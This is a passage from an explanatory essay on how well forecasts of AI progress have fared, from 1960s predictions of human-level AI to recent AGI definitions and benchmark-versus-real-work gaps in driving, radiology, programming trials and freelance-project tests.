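This makes the task forecasts look far more stable, but the tasks were expected sooner, so their dates could move up by fewer years. The expected wait fell by roughly a third for both HLMI (from about 37 years to 24) and full automation (from 142 to 93). The median answers in Alexander's table put the tasks an average of six years away in 2022. Their expected dates then moved one year earlier while another year passed, so that wait also fell by about a third. The comparison is rough, because the six years come from median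 answers and the one-year shift from averaged curves. It suggests that researchers shortened both kinds of forecast by a similar proportion, and that the general dates moved by more years mostly because they were further away.

### Why wording matters more for broad targets

A change in a question's wording also shifts the forecast date more when the milestone is further away. For a typical task in 2016, the researchers gave a 10% chance after five years and 50% after ten, so the probability rose by eight points a year. If a change of wording makes people ten points less confident, it delays the 50% date by a little over a year. The combined 2023 forecast for HLMI rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, or about two points a year, so the same loss of confidence delays the date by about five years. For full automation, Adamczewski's calculation with the original method gives 20% in 2051 and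 50% in 2110, or about half a point a year, so the delay is about 20 years.

The curve for full automation is so flat partly because it averages people who disagree completely. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group who gave probabilities near zero and another who gave probabilities near one. The average can therefore reach 50% in a year that hardly anyone considers the likely date, and a wording that moves a modest number of people from one group to the other will shift that year by decades.

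A broad target also requires respondents to make more assumptions. Machines can do "every task" only when they can do the hardest one, so the answer depends on which hard tasks the respondent thinks of. Suppose someone thinks of ten difficult occupations and gives each a 90% chance of being automatable by 2060. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one breakthrough would settle all ten, the chance is 90%. Someone who thinks about AI as a whole may well answer 90%, while someone who has just gone through a list of occupations may be closer to 35%, and both answers are consistent with the same estimate for each occupation.

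The researchers' 2023 answers about tasks and about HLMI do not fit together well either. They put HLMI 24 years away but a solution to a long-standing mathematical problem 27 years away. Both forecasts could be right, since human workers hardly ever solve such problems and machines might outperform them without solving many, but few respondents are likely to have had this in mind. They had probably not checked their HLMI forecast against the hardest tasks it covers.

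Wording also affects forecasts on specific questions. Levermore compared two versions of ten task questions from 2016, one with fixed years and one with fixed probabilities. The version with fixed years gave a later forecast in five cases, the same in three and an earlier one in two. For a top-40 song, the fixed-probability version put a 50% chance ten years away, but the fixed-year version gave a 27.5% chance at ten years. For retail salespeople in 2023, the median respondent with fixed years gave a 50% chance by 2043, while at least four in five of those with fixed probabilities put the 50% point earlier. The effect was less consistent in the task questions and moved the dates by fewer years. It may have been stronger for retail salespeople because a single occupation is still a fairly broad target.

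In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers, some of whom had answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016, when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a combined 50% date of 2060, nearly the same as the 2061 from the 2016 survey. The word "almost" should have made the date noticeably earlier, because it lets forecasters leave out the few hardest tasks, which decide the date under the stricter definition. Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" should have made almost no difference, but it moved the date by 77 years in the 2016 survey.

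## Forecasts of human-level AI since the 1950s: a target without a unit or an agreed endpoint

People had been giving dates for human-level AI for almost sixty years when AI Impacts ran its first survey. Most of the early dates have passed, and the forecasters had no measure of progress comparable to a chess rating, from which they could have seen earlier that they were wrong. They also meant different things by human-level AI, from a machine that does most jobs to one that outthinks every scientist. Since 2020, researchers have written definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with explicit tests or scores, but the best-known forecasters still disagree about what they are predicting.

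### The early dates

Simon's twenty-year forecast about human work dates from 1960, not 1965 as many writers say. Muehlhauser doubts that it was about human-level AI because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This reason is fairly weak, since people would have a comparative advantage somewhere even if machines were better at everything. Simon distinguished what machines could do from what it would be profitable to use them for, as the AI Impacts surveys later did.

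In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 Good's expected date was 1994, 16 years later, give or take ten years, for an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". A more famous forecast comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, which quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The quotation may not be genuine, because Minsky denied having said it and Muehlhauser found many errors elsewhere in the article, including the name "Ronald Turing" for Alan Turing.

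Even genuine quotations can give a one-sided picture. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the information theorist Claude Shannon, who in 1961 confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. But in a panel discussion the same year, which Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon said that efficient machines for translation or pattern recognition might require a type of computer that did not yet exist.

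Forecasts in a 1972 poll were much more cautious than the famous statements. Donald Michie, who had bet against Levy four years earlier, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer, 50 years, was longer than in almost any later survey. The poll seems to have offered only five answers, so some people may have chosen 50 because 35 was not available. Still, the poll does little to support the idea that researchers have always said "twenty years". Published predictions probably lean early because people are more likely to publish a prediction that AI is coming soon, as AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* argues.

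Opinion was even more pessimistic at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said it would never happen. Only nine expected it within 25 years.

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Like the AI Impacts surveys, it used the term high-level machine intelligence, but it set a much easier target, a machine that matches or beats a typical person in "most human professions". The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Only the first date has passed, and the absence of such a machine by then is very little evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because the forecast gave it only a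 10% chance.

The result depended on who answered. Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies, 72 of them from people who had attended conferences on AGI. The conference group's median date for a 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited AI authors. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that they should perhaps have explained the phrase "most human professions", which could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people have.

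| Forecast | What would arrive | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any human work | By 1980 | 20 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest science | 1978 | 16 |
| Good, 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | 1994, give or take 10 years | 24 |
| Michie's poll, 1972 (median) | Adult human intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13 (median) | Most professions at a typical human's level | 2040 | About 27 |

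### Is AI always twenty years away?

The best-known study of such forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 AI predictions in its database, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. In 34 of them, the date was 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala took this as weak evidence for an old joke that AI is always about twenty years away, which is near enough to make the work seem important and far enough that the forecaster will retire before anyone can prove them wrong. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

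Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical forecasts. Many people have repeated this finding, but it came from a spreadsheet error. Grace discovered the error (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016), and Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. The column they used to identify experts recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, for example by relying on expert authority or by building a model, so several people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, were in both groups.

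Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by who had made them. Among AGI researchers, 54% of forecasts put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of the forecasts in that last group put it more than 75 years away. AGI researchers may have given shorter forecasts because they knew more, or because people who already thought AGI was near were more likely to choose the field.

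The cluster around twenty years remained after the correction, but it is not evidence that the forecasts are wrong. Fifteen of the predicted dates had passed by 2012, and those failed forecasts had lead times similar to the rest. Whether a twenty-year forecast fails depends on when someone makes it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. His lead time of about 17 years was in the same range as Simon's and Good's, but his forecast may be wrong by only a few years.

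The database also cannot show that people kept saying "twenty years" decade after decade. Of the 65 forecasts by individuals that Muehlhauser examined from the same collection, 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, 18 came from a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and only three dated from between 1971 and 1992. A forecast of 16 to 25 years made in the 2011 and 2012 interviews would fall between 2027 and 2037, so it is still unresolved.

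### Nothing to check halfway

Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why experts do badly has held up better than their comparison of experts with non-experts. Research on expert judgement suggests that people become good at predictions when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who forecasts human-level AI finds out after decades, if ever.

McCarthy's bet about chess shows how a partial score would have let people check forecasts of human-level AI before they came due. To beat Levy in 1978, programs had to gain almost 90 rating points a year from 1968. At that rate they would have reached about 2030 in 1974, but the best program that year was rated just above 1600. Programs were therefore clearly more than 400 points behind schedule with four years left.

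In 1970, halfway to Simon's deadline, computers could play passable chess and prove some theorems, but nobody could say whether that was half of all human work or a hundredth of it. A forecaster could treat each new program as confirmation and each failure as a temporary obstacle. Good moved the date by 16 years with no way to measure whether that was too many or too few.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between progress that needs only steady work, which people can often schedule, and progress that needs a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They thought hardly anyone could predict when that proof would come. They considered AI even harder to predict, because mathematicians at least knew exactly what they needed to prove, whereas AI researchers did not know which ideas were missing.

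Some forecasters used computing power as their unit. All three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992 projected its growth until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Hsu's team used a similar method in chess, but chess programmers had measured how many rating points extra speed was worth. The forecasters had no such measurement for general intelligence, so they had to assume that a machine as powerful as a brain would soon be as capable as a person. Armstrong and Sotala argue that this works only if no new ideas are needed, which many of these forecasters did not try to show.

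### From one skill to all the others

Without a measure of general capability, people have used single achievements as a guide. Douglas Hofstadter did so in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book about minds and machines. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes a passage in which Hofstadter asks whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone, and answers no. He says that any program that good would have "general intelligence", and might refuse a game because it was bored and would rather discuss poetry. On this view, a program that could beat everyone at chess was as far away as human-level AI.

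Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote the review when Deep Blue had played Kasparov but not yet beaten him in a match. He already considered Hofstadter's prediction disproved. Deep Blue played superbly but could not determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But he thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out the machine's weaknesses. Deep Blue still could not do this when it won the rematch in 1997.

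General models have since reversed the order that Hofstadter expected. Language models can discuss poetry and prove famous theorems, but AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* (2026) shows that in June 2026, forecasters gave only a 71% chance that one would beat a top grandmaster at chess by the end of 2028. Hofstadter had expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he described watching machines master chess, Go, translation and writing. When asked how soon AI might eclipse people, he wavered between five years, 20 years and "I have no idea."

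The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the opposite inference, that success at one task means general intelligence is near. He called it the first-step fallacy, a term from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit it assume that all AI research lies on one path to human-level AI, so even a trivial improvement to a program brings the goal closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the Moon. Early researchers reasoned this way about chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought.

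Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, renewed the criticism in 2021. People had hailed Deep Blue, then IBM's quiz program Watson, then OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a first step. Mitchell argued that such systems often succeed through shortcuts, statistical patterns that give the right answer on a test but fail in a new situation. She also argued that the main thing they lack is common sense.

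The criticism fits Deep Blue well, since its methods were of little use outside chess, but it fits GPT-3 badly. A forum reply to Mitchell's *Why AI is harder than we think* objected that GPT-3, unlike Deep Blue, could learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions. GPT-3's successors could pass exams in dozens of subjects, write software and solve open problems in mathematics, without researchers inventing a separate method for each. The reply also questioned the usual lesson drawn from chess being easier for machines than walking. It suggested that if chess and Go had been easy for machines all along, mathematics and physics might be too. For mathematics, this proved more accurate than most forecasts from the time.

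Mitchell was right that some abilities would lag behind. The paper names self-driving cars, household robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved harder than expected. ChatGPT appeared the following year, but in June 2026 AI Digest still listed robots that fold laundry for consumers as a future event. Skills that a model can learn from text arrived close together, while some physical skills took longer.

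One success is therefore stronger evidence that the others will follow when the skills are closely linked. Suppose general capability requires ten skills, each with an 80% chance of arriving by 2035. As in the earlier example of ten occupations, the chance of having all ten depends on whether they arrive separately. It is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, if they are independent, and 80% if one advance brings them all together. A forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely would estimate about 45%.

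Now suppose that five of the skills arrive. If the skills are independent, this has no bearing on the other five, and the chance of getting all of those by 2035 is still 0.8⁵, or 33%. Dreyfus's monkey is an extreme case of this. If the skills are linked, the other five are certain. The five successes are also evidence that the skills are linked, since they had an 80% chance of happening if the skills are linked and 33% if they are not. The undecided forecaster should now raise the probability that they are linked to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.33), or 71%. The chance of getting the remaining five becomes 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.33, or about 80%.

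A run of separate successes can justify much more confidence about general capability if the successes are a fair sample of the skills required. They probably are not, because the skills that language models acquired first have plenty of written examples to learn from, and models may lack the remaining skills because there are few examples of them.

### Attempts to fix the endpoint

A list of required skills at least makes it possible to tell when an AI system has all of them. The Metaculus question on general AI requires a single system to meet four main requirements. It must pass a two-hour Turing test and control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car from instructions. It must also average at least 90% on MMLU, with no subject below 75%, and score at least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark.

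Such a question resolves only when a system meets every requirement, so a delay in robotics could keep it open for years after AI had taken over most office work. It could also resolve too early for someone interested in jobs, because none of the requirements involves doing a job for a week without supervision.

Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on Metaculus's AGI questions fell from 50 years to about five, counting from 2025. The median forecast was April 2030 in early 2025. By March 2026 it had moved to September 2032, according to a copy of the page at Longterm Wiki, and by early December 2026 it was back at April 2030. AI solved two Millennium problems in autumn 2026, but neither solution meets any of the four requirements.

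A group at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaced the single endpoint with a scale in *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023). A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. The scale also classifies systems as narrow or general, depending on whether they perform at that level on one task or on a wide range of tasks. Deep Blue was a narrow virtuoso, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but only "emerging", the lowest level of AI on the scale. These levels let people disagree about AGI more precisely, but they can't settle whether a forecast came true, because Morris and colleagues did not supply a set of tasks for measuring them.

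*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) does provide a numerical score for AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities that psychologists measure in people, such as general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%.

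A forecaster can extrapolate from a score, as Kurzweil did in chess. The score rose about 30 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. This estimate is very fragile because it relies on only two measurements. Both models also scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so there was no progress to extrapolate for that ability. The total also treats the ten abilities as interchangeable, but for work that needs all ten, the lowest score matters more than the average. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory would score 90%, yet it might be a poor employee because it could never learn the job.

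### The dates people give now

In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the originality that produces new science. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test has an unusually clear endpoint, but almost no human worker could pass it.

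Legg's forecast is for a lower target, "Minimal AGI", which is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do but need not match exceptional achievements like Einstein's. *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026) reports the estimate, which Legg made in late November and called provisional. Hassabis's date is a year or two later, but he is forecasting something harder, so the two may hardly disagree. If Minimal AGI arrives in 2027, Legg's 2008 forecast of the mid-2020s will have been only a year or two early, though in 2008 Legg wrote of "human level AI" and had not yet separated the minimal kind from the full one.

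Forecasting platforms were more cautious in June 2026. AI Digest, which collects forecasts from Metaculus and from Manifold, where people bet with play money, listed a 32% chance of AGI before 2028, 55% before 2030 and 72% before 2035. The page does not define AGI, and its numbers, which come from separate questions, are slightly inconsistent. It listed an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 but only 78% before 2040, which should be at least as likely. The two-point gap is small, but it is a reason not to read much into small changes in the forecasts. Forecasters who extrapolate measured capability often avoid the term AGI and predict the date of something narrower, such as the automation of AI research.

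Different definitions explain only part of the spread. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They also find that surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this agreement between independent methods as stronger evidence than any single method provides. The methods are probably less independent than they suggest, because forecasters follow the same news and read one another's forecasts.

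Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much the date matters in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, AI will meet a list of requirements consisting mostly of exams and programming problems well before it can do the open-ended work that makes up much of most jobs.

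## From test scores to unsupervised work

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score almost exactly and still be wrong about how much work the same system will do. Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey were close on most of its benchmarks, but they predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue and about three times the actual number of Americans worried about technology. Benchmark tasks are mostly short and self-contained, and their answers can be checked. Jobs also include long tasks, unusual cases and results that only an expert can judge, and employers need time to reorganise around a new tool. Useful work has therefore often come later than the scores suggested, though revenue grew faster than almost anyone forecast.

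### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a system does each step of a task correctly 99% of the time, and the task has 100 steps. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the chance of finishing the task correctly is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The same system scores 99% on a benchmark of single steps, so the benchmark looks saturated. But the system needs 99.3% accuracy per step to complete half of the long tasks, and 99.99% to complete 99% of them. A few flawed questions in the benchmark would hide differences that small.

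The completion rate also rises unevenly. With a 95% success rate per step, the system completes fewer than 1% of the long tasks. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%, although its benchmark score has risen by less than one point. Someone who extrapolates only from completed tasks may see almost no progress for years and then fail to predict a rapid rise.

Real systems can notice some of their mistakes. If this system caught and repaired half of them, its effective reliability would be 99.5% per step, and it would complete 61% of the tasks. The number of steps also varies between systems. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60 on tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. At 99% reliability per turn, they would complete 79% and 55% of the tasks, respectively, unless Claude's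 extra turns went into checking its work.

In programming, AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR's time-horizon measure relies on this pattern, but the pattern does not hold for all work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Compounding errors therefore explain failures within one kind of work better than they explain differences between kinds, where a single missing skill can matter more than the length of the task.

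### Rare cases on the road and in the hospital

Driverless cars did well on tests long before they were useful. In 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a driverless race through the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle travelled about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 six finished a course with traffic and junctions on a former air base.

Companies then made forecasts about their own products. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without having launched such a car. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the car to supervise. Waymo, owned by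 Google's parent company, came much closer to the dates people had given. It opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, but did not open one to everyone in San Francisco or Los Angeles until 2024. A forecast that some driverless taxi would carry the public by 2021 was correct, but forecasts that such cars would be common by then were wrong by years.

Much of the delay came from situations that a car seldom meets. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that its cars cause no more than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need them to drive about 300 million miles without one, because at that rate the chance of going that far without a death is e⁻³, or about 5%. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take 60 years. Simulations and minor crashes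 provide earlier evidence, but finishing a 132-mile course provides almost no evidence of safety at this level.

Radiology has the same problem with rare cases. In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. The first test results seemed to support this. In 2017 a Stanford group reported that its system CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. But in 2018, Zech and colleagues trained similar models and found that they did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in three of five comparisons.

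Even a system that works equally well everywhere can raise mostly false alarms when the disease is rare. Suppose it recognises 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. On a test set in which half the patients have cancer, 90% of its alarms are correct. In a screening programme where five of every 1,000 people have cancer, it raises about 104 alarms per 1,000 people screened, of which only four or five, or about 4%, are correct. A radiologist then has to rule out the false alarms.

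Both of Hinton's dates have passed, and hospitals still depend on radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016, according to The New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. That forecast is much narrower, since radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. But his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if AI would take over most of the job.

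### Work without an answer key

No program can easily check whether a client would accept an architect's drawings. In the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety runs with Scale AI, human evaluators normally compare each AI result with work by a paid professional. The Center tried replacing them with an AI agent that opened both sets of files and judged whether a client would accept the AI's version. The developers calibrated the agent on four earlier models, so that it passed about 3% of their projects, as the human evaluators had. But it passed far too many projects by two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%.

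For example, one client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge would notice that the picture wasn't made from the 3D model only by opening the model in the right software, which AI agents still do badly. The automated judge still ranked the AI models well, so a forecaster could have used it to see which ones were improving, but would have been wrong by a factor of two or three when using it to estimate how much work they could do.

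The lack of an answer key also slows training. In a 2025 interview discussed in the newsletter Understanding AI, the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy criticised reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct final answers. The model may write thousands of words of reasoning, but the only feedback is whether the end result was right, which Karpathy compared to "sucking supervision through a straw". People can review their work and find the step that went wrong. Karpathy expected a "decade of agents", whereas AI leaders had called 2025 the year of agents. His argument implies faster progress in mathematics, where a computer can at least check the result, than in work that nobody can grade automatically.

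People can also misjudge the value of AI in their own work, as METR found in a trial with programmers.

### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task took about two hours, and a random draw with even odds decided whether the developer could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

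The developers forecast that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Economics experts forecast a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Both groups of experts had a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After finishing, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

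The experts' forecasts were reasonable given the earlier evidence. Two experiments had found time savings of 56% and 21%, but on artificial tasks. In the first, programmers had to write a very simple web server that passed tests they could see. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial worked on projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code, with strict standards for contributions. The researchers found evidence that five of the 20 possible causes they examined contributed to the slowdown, and warned that many of these were specific to this setting. The trial had only 16 developers, so it is weak evidence about programmers in general, but it is much better evidence that confidence in AI tools can differ from their measured effect.

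The 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speed-up.

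The true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they left some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. If all tasks take equally long by hand, and developers leave out the 30% on which AI would save 80% of the time and submit the rest, on which it saves 4%, the experiment measures a saving of 4% instead of about 27%. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off, and had trouble measuring time when developers ran several agents at once. It considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement, but thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

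The 18% saving for returning developers is close to the 24% they had forecast for the tools of early 2025. Their forecast may have been less than a year early, and AI tools had improved quickly in that time.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the bolder forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. That did not happen in general. In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Code had written about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That figure leaves out other AI tools and code that people copied from a chatbot, so AI's total share was higher, but still well short of 90%.

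Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). That was a year after Amodei's three-to-six-month window ended, although the figure doesn't show when the share first passed 90%. Amodei had not said whose code he meant or how to count it. His forecast was wrong on its natural reading, though it was at most about a year early if read generously as applying only to Anthropic, an unusually keen user of AI.

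The share is also weaker evidence of replaced labour than it seems. According to the filing, daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If people wrote even 5% of that, each engineer would still be writing more than twice as much as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing line by line, so correctly forecasting the share would not have meant forecasting unsupervised programming. The increase in code also does not imply an equal increase in useful software, because AI can write longer code that does the same thing. Becker and colleagues had avoided counting lines for this reason.

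### Slow adoption and fast revenue

Employers may take years to start using an AI system that can do a job. Understanding AI compares AI to electric motors, an example the economist Paul David used in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Companies sold electric motors from the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one large shaft. Owners gained the most from electricity once each workstation had its own motor, which required redesigning the building. If companies have to reorganise in a similar way for AI, its economic effects could come decades after a correct forecast of its abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect such changes to determine how quickly those effects arrive.

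An MIT study from July 2025 that critics of AI often cite doesn't show that companies had no use for AI. Critics cite it for the claim that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects brought little or no return, but according to Understanding AI, that failure rate applied to custom-built tools. Pilots with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time, which is still a failure rate of more than half.

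Epoch AI and Todd report several forecasts of AI's use and revenue that were too low. If slow adoption were the only explanation, such forecasts should have been too high. Revenue here is annualised, meaning current revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Who forecast what | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents: revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
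| Most forecasters, according to Todd: share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Superforecasters: revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI Digest respondents: Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% |

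Part of the first error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure may explain about $6 billion of the $14 billion gap. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of nearly five in one year.

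Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the result about 81% of the time on average. The figure was only 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern. Epoch AI suggests that respondents had less good data to extrapolate from on questions about real-world effects. Public concern, the one quantity in the table that they overestimated, had barely moved during 2024.

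Revenue comes mostly from help that a person then checks, and some customers are also paying to try out AI in the hope that it will be worth more later. Revenue can therefore grow rapidly while AI does very little unsupervised work and has only small effects on the whole economy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, and that none had appeared.

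### Tests on whole projects

Since 2025, several groups have measured directly how much paid work AI can do from start to finish. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, worth over $140,000 and more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects average at least 25 hours each. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best score of 2.5%, or six projects, in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects.

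Some of that gain came from better conditions. The newer models had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised drafts until it accepted one. Still, the log-odds of success rose by about 2.0 in under eight months, faster than the average of 1.6 a year on MATH. At the same rate, the score would pass 50% in early 2027. That projection is unreliable because it uses only two measurements, taken under different conditions. Even so, a score of 15.8% gives little reason to think most freelance work is safe for a decade.

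AI does much better on GDPval, which measures the same kind of ability. OpenAI built the benchmark's tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*). Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, but they don't have to use the AI's work. In updated results, the best model won or tied in roughly 74% of comparisons. A 2025 forecast that AI would match professionals on most real tasks within about a year would be right on GDPval and clearly wrong on the Remote Labor Index.

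The difference comes partly from the kinds of work tested. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D design, video and audio, while much of GDPval consists of documents and spreadsheets. Neither benchmark covers a whole job, because someone has already worked out what the client wants and collected the files. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on such tests to rise along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean full automation.

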